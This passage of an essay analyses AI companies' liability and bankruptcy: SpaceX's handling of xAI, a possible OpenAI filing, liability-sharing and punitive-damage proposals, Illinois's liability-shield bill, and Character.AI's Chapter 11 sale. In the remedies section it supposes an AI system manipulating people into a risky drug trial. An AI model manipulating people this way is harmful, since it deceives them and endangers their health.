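Parent companies have the same limited liability as other shareholders. They usually have wealth that a subsidiary's victims would want to claim, which gives them a strong interest in keeping the subsidiary's debts separate. When SpaceX bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, it kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary, with xAI's debts and legal liabilities separate from SpaceX's, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026).

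That separation may not have lasted. Musk said in May that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" (Bernama, *Musk Says xAI to No Longer Operate as Separate Company*, 2026). But in August, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) still called xAI a subsidiary. If SpaceX has absorbed xAI, it probably owes xAI's debts itself, and victims would not need to pierce the corporate veil to collect from it.

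A parent company is more exposed to liability if it took part in the harmful conduct, for instance by running the safety tests or deciding to release the model. A business partner that built the model into its own products is also more exposed. Victims could bring direct claims over that conduct and refuse to release them, so all four premises could hold.

*Purdue* may not help victims who instead try to pierce the corporate veil. Because any creditor could argue that a parent and its AI subsidiary were one company, that claim would probably belong to the subsidiary's bankruptcy estate under the Brenntag ruling, and the estate could settle it over the victims' objections.

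Even where all four premises hold, the ruling may deter owners only modestly, because they may expect it to raise the price of a settlement only somewhat. After the ruling, the Sacklers agreed to pay only about $1 billion more than they had offered before.

### Whether OpenAI might file for bankruptcy

In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI over alleged harms to children and adults who used ChatGPT. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, said bankruptcy was "now on the table" for the company. The post counts around 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI, plus 29 over copyright. The count is unofficial and may be slightly high, since the Pennsylvania complaint on the list appears to be against Character.AI. The post also says that some analysts already expected OpenAI to run short of funding by 2027, without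 allowing for the lawsuits, and points to Johnson & Johnson's use of bankruptcy in the talc cases.

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to their total cost, because courts may dismiss many of them and others may settle for small sums. Johnson & Johnson is also a weak precedent for using bankruptcy this way, because its attempts failed. Like Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary, OpenAI could fail the financial-distress test as long as investors kept funding it. A funding crisis would make a filing much more plausible, because OpenAI would then be in financial distress.

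Bankruptcy might not stop the states either. Under section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code, the automatic stay does not apply to governments enforcing safety and consumer-protection laws. The states could probably continue their suits to judgment, but they would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy.

*Purdue* would not prevent OpenAI from reorganizing and discharging its own debts. The ruling would matter to any executives, investors or partners whom the plaintiffs had also sued. Shareholders would have another reason to avoid Chapter 11, because they generally cannot keep their stakes over creditors' objections unless the creditors are paid in full. Losing those stakes could cost the owners of a company as valuable as OpenAI more than the lawsuits would.

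### Proposed remedies

Several proposals are meant to make developers take into account harm that they could not pay for. Under Friedman's shared residual liability, if one leading developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the others would cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness. State guaranty funds do something similar when an insurer fails. In the earlier example, the rivals of the $20 billion developer would owe the remaining $105 billion. With a 1 percent chance of that happening, their expected cost would be $1.05 billion, so they would gain by pressing the developer to take the $500 million precaution, or even by paying for it themselves.

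A developer might take more risks if it knew that its rivals would pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's main answer is to make the rivals pay only after the developer has exhausted its own money. The developer would then have as much to lose as it does today, when victims bear the losses it cannot cover. He admits that bankrupting a developer could interrupt valuable safety work or pass its technology to less careful buyers, so he also considers making rivals pay before the developer runs out of money.

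His suggested formula for measuring riskiness seems a more serious weakness. It uses computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is, so spending heavily on safety would not reduce a developer's share of the bill. A major AI disaster would also probably depress every developer's share price just when developers had to pay.

If the developer had to insure against the full $125 billion in harm, an insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge at least $1.25 billion, so the developer would save money by taking the $500 million precaution. Compulsory insurance would also make it harder to escape liability by moving assets between subsidiaries, since the insurer would pay regardless of which subsidiary held the group's money.

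Insurers do not know how to price catastrophic AI risk. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, there are hardly any quantitative models of it, and managers tend not to think about such extreme costs. The essay suggests that a collective scheme like the nuclear industry's might eventually work. Weil opposes that model because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what nuclear operators owe. He thinks a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing the catastrophe.

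Weil would instead impose punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system does limited harm but could easily have done far more. He imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial. Participants who fell ill could recover damages for their injuries and for the larger catastrophe a similar system might have caused. The developer would pay while it still had money and the courts still functioned.

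The proposal depends on how often near misses happen. If they are ten times as common as catastrophes, a developer with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of a near miss. If it has $20 billion to lose, its expected penalty is up to $2 billion, more than enough to justify the $500 million precaution. But that is only 2 percent of the $100 billion expected cost of a million deaths. Weil accepts that punitive damages would not work for the most extreme risks if near misses are rare, and says that regulators might then have to approve models in advance.

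Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, with billions of dollars depending on the estimate. The Supreme Court has limited punitive damages on constitutional grounds, saying in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would rarely be valid. Weil's proposal could require much higher multiples, so this limit may be its most serious legal obstacle.

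### Limits on liability granted by statute

A legislature can also remove liability altogether, and then neither the company nor its owners would need bankruptcy to avoid it. Illinois considered a bill of this kind, SB 3444, in 2026. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would generally have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. A critical harm is death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological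 or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the AI, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer whose carelessness helped a terrorist kill 99 people with such a weapon could therefore be held liable, but would be shielded if the terrorist killed 100.

OpenAI said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card." Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind is typically legally irrelevant when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. The critics have the better case because the bill would have removed the threat of damages for careless mistakes in the disasters where care matters most.

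The Illinois bill never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The state later enacted a different law, SB 315, which requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Trump administration has also spoken against liability exemptions. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). He later said that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

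Bessent's statements do not bind Congress, which could still pass an exemption. His position also does little about the 10 percent chance of human extinction he mentioned because, as Weil points out, nobody would be left to sue.

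## Character.AI's bankruptcy as a test case

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters. Families had sued it over the deaths of their children before it filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It is now selling its business through the bankruptcy court, and most US states have objected to the terms. The case is far smaller than Purdue's, but as in Purdue's case, the company probably cannot pay everyone, while its founders and a business partner, Google, have money of their own.

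### The lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 in February 2024, after sexualized conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in a Florida federal court. She accused Google of helping to build the technology. In May 2025 the judge let most of her case go ahead, including claims against Google.

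Other families brought similar suits. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle several of the suits, including Garcia's. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. Any family that Character.AI had not paid by October would have to seek payment alongside its other creditors. Google has not filed for bankruptcy, so it would still owe whatever it had agreed to pay.

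The settlements bind only the people who were part of them. On October 29, a minor identified only as A.D. filed a statement through her guardian about the sale, according to *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026).

### Google's $2.7 billion deal

In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought its founders to Google. Some employees had worried about how the chatbots were affecting children, according to The Information's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning*. After the deal, Character.AI largely stopped developing its own models to focus on its chatbot platform, Capital Brief reported in *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* (the headline figure is in Australian dollars).

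Like the $11 billion that the Sacklers took out of Purdue, the deal enriched the owners of a company that later went bankrupt. But the Sacklers' money came from Purdue's own accounts, while Google's came from outside Character.AI. Press reports at the time said that most of it would go to buying out Character.AI's shareholders, including Shazeer, while the company kept its platform and received some new funding. If Google paid the shareholders directly, that money never belonged to Character.AI, and its creditors would ordinarily have no claim to it.

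Creditors might argue that the Google deal was a fraudulent transfer because Character.AI gave up a license and its technical leaders while its owners collected most of the price. No one appears to have alleged this, and the claim would be difficult to win. The license was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could keep using the technology, and its founders were not company property and were free to leave. Creditors would also have to show that the company was insolvent at the time or meant to keep money from them. Nobody had yet sued over a death, and Google had just paid billions of dollars.

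Time limits would be another obstacle. Section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code lets an estate reverse transfers made within two years before the filing, here since October 12, 2024. The Google deal happened about two months before that date. State law often allows four years, and section 544(b) lets the estate use state law on creditors' behalf. If the time limit on a state-law claim had not expired by the day of the filing, the estate generally has two more years to bring it. Even then, section 546(e) protects many payments for shares when the money passes through banks, and it might cover a buyout of shareholders.

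### How far the lawsuits caused the filing

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that Character.AI told the court its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had contributed to its failure to generate enough cash. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, as citing "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds."

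Character.AI's operating problems look larger than its legal ones. It was losing $8 to $9 million a month, or roughly $100 million a year. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that the company said in its filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but the business was unsustainable even without them. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. By 2025, when it faced two lawsuits over harmful content shown to children, it was already looking for a buyer or new funding, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*.

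The lawsuits probably cost Character.AI more than its legal bills, though. The company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats in November 2025, after families sued, and presumably lost users as a result. Unresolved claims over children's deaths would also have put off investors. The lawsuits seem to have hastened the failure of a company that was already losing too much money to survive on its own. Because its financial distress was real, Character.AI should easily pass the Third Circuit's financial distress test, which Johnson & Johnson's talc subsidiary failed.

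### The sales to Disney and Smirks and Pangs

In 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's copyrighted characters. A year later the two companies negotiated a deal. On September 18, 2026, less than four weeks before the filing, they signed agreements that gave Disney the right to recruit certain employees, according to *32 states say Character.ai sale rules block bids that would beat Disney* (Rijo, 2026). Disney took on 66 of the company's 86 staff and hired its former chief executive. It budgeted $180 million for the staff, according to the title of *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* (Lang, 2026), and offered the company itself $20 million.

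Those two figures suggest a problem for anyone injured by an AI company. Much of such a company's value may lie in its researchers and engineers, whom a bankruptcy estate cannot sell. A rival can hire them without paying the creditors anything. Such hiring is ordinary and lawful, but it may leave the estate worth far less than the business seemed to be worth a few months earlier.

Disney's $20 million buys a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and what the company calls "certain Company claims," which are legal claims that Character.AI owns and could bring against others. They do not include the families' lawsuits, which Character.AI does not own and cannot sell. If they include any claims against Disney, buying them would have much the same effect as a release, since Disney would not sue itself.

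The rest of the business went to auction on December 1. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform, including the brand, the apps and the AI models, with a bid of over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash. The company announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) and named Immersive Holdings as the backup bidder. The court has not yet approved either sale. It will hold a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company hopes to complete both sales around December 31.

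### The states' objections

On October 14, two days after the filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer. They wanted the court to deal with privacy and the protection of minors before the company sold its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*. All of them, along with Florida and the U.S. Trustee, later objected to the auction rules.

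The states also objected that a rival had to bid too much, at least $21.7 million, to replace Disney. Disney had already paid $5.5 million that the company would keep whoever won, so a Disney win would bring in only another $14.5 million. If a rival won, the estate would owe Disney a $700,000 break-up fee. Any rival bid above $15.2 million would therefore have left creditors better off, but the rules excluded any below $21.7 million. The arithmetic supports the states, although Disney's eventual win at $20 million does not show whether anyone would have bid between $15.2 million and $21.7 million.

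The states also objected to releases that Character.AI had given Disney and the former chief executive before it filed for bankruptcy. Eight of them called Disney's bid "nothing more than a veiled attempt to buy releases," quoted in Rijo's *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (2026). According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the proposed Disney sale order would treat the sale and the September agreements as one integrated transaction and approve their terms, including "releases."

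A company can release only its own claims, so these releases should not stop a family from suing Disney or the former chief executive over their own conduct. The releases could still reduce what creditors recover. Because a release gives up a legal claim, the estate might be able to reverse one given shortly before bankruptcy as a fraudulent transfer if the company received too little in return. That would be much harder once a court had approved the release. This is an inference from general bankruptcy law, but it would explain why the states asked the court not to "bless" the earlier decisions.

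Judge Brendan Shannon said at a hearing on October 30 that he would overrule the objections, and he entered the auction rules on November 4. Rijo reported that before then the company had removed a term that treated creditors' silence as consent to the sale. His ruling covered only the bidding process, so the court still has to decide whether to approve the Disney order and its releases.

The company has only partly addressed the states' concerns about users' data. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard contract for buyers of the platform contained none of the states' nine conditions. In December the company said that it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts, or the data associated with them, to Smirks and Pangs. Adults' chats will move with the platform so that those users can keep using it,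 and the company denies that it is selling the chats to a data buyer.

That promise may leave gaps. Someone who was 16 when Setzer died is an adult now, and the company's wording does not clearly cover what that person wrote as a child. The company can also exclude only accounts it knows belong to minors. If it shuts down after the sale, someone will have to preserve the chats it keeps, because they may be evidence in lawsuits.

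### What injured families might recover

The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, counting the $5.5 million that Disney has already paid. Character.AI estimated its liabilities at $50 to $100 million. Based on those figures, creditors might recover between 45 and 89 cents on the dollar, but families will probably receive less.

Creditors with collateral are entitled to its value first. The estate must then pay the costs of the bankruptcy, including fees for lawyers and investment bankers, followed by priority debts such as certain wages and taxes. Running the platform until the sale closes also costs money. At the old rate of $8 to $9 million a month, the company would lose more than $20 million between the filing and December 31, though its monthly losses have probably fallen since most of its staff left.

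The liabilities figure is also uncertain, because it is a range that a debtor selects on a form and may leave out injury claims that nobody has yet valued. Bankruptcy judges generally cannot try wrongful-death claims, so a federal district court might have to decide what a family is owed before the estate could pay it. A few large awards could greatly reduce everyone's share. However, liability insurance might pay some families money that does not come from the sales.

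### Who can still be sued

The automatic stay halts the families' suits against Character.AI, but states can still enforce consumer-protection law against it. If the company liquidates, it will receive no discharge, but it will have little besides insurance to pay a judgment.

Smirks and Pangs would take the platform free and clear of Character.AI's debts but would be responsible for its own conduct in running the chatbots. If a family argued instead that Smirks and Pangs, or Disney with its 66 former Character.AI employees, was the old company under another name, that claim would probably belong to the estate under the Third Circuit's Brenntag ruling. The estate could settle the claim without asking the family, and might already have released it in Disney's case.

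The *Purdue* ruling matters most for the founders and Google, because no plan can end families' direct claims against them without the families' consent. The releases that the states objected to covered Disney and the former chief executive, not Google or the founders, but a later plan could offer Google and the founders releases in return for a contribution. Delaware judges disagree on what counts as consent, so a judge could decide that a family consented by returning its ballot without ticking the opt-out box.

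Shazeer, like the Sacklers, has been sued personally, in his case by Garcia, and has wealth outside the company that a release would protect. But no court has found him liable, and he did not take profits out of Character.AI as the Sacklers did from Purdue. If the bankruptcy estate has a claim over the 2024 deal, Google and the founders could settle it without the families' consent.

Character.AI is an imperfect example of the judgment-proof problem because Google can afford to pay any likely judgment in full. A family that had not settled might recover little from the bankruptcy but still be paid in full if it could prove that Google shared responsibility for the harm. Victims of an AI company without such a partner could recover only from the estate, any insurance and any individuals they could prove liable.
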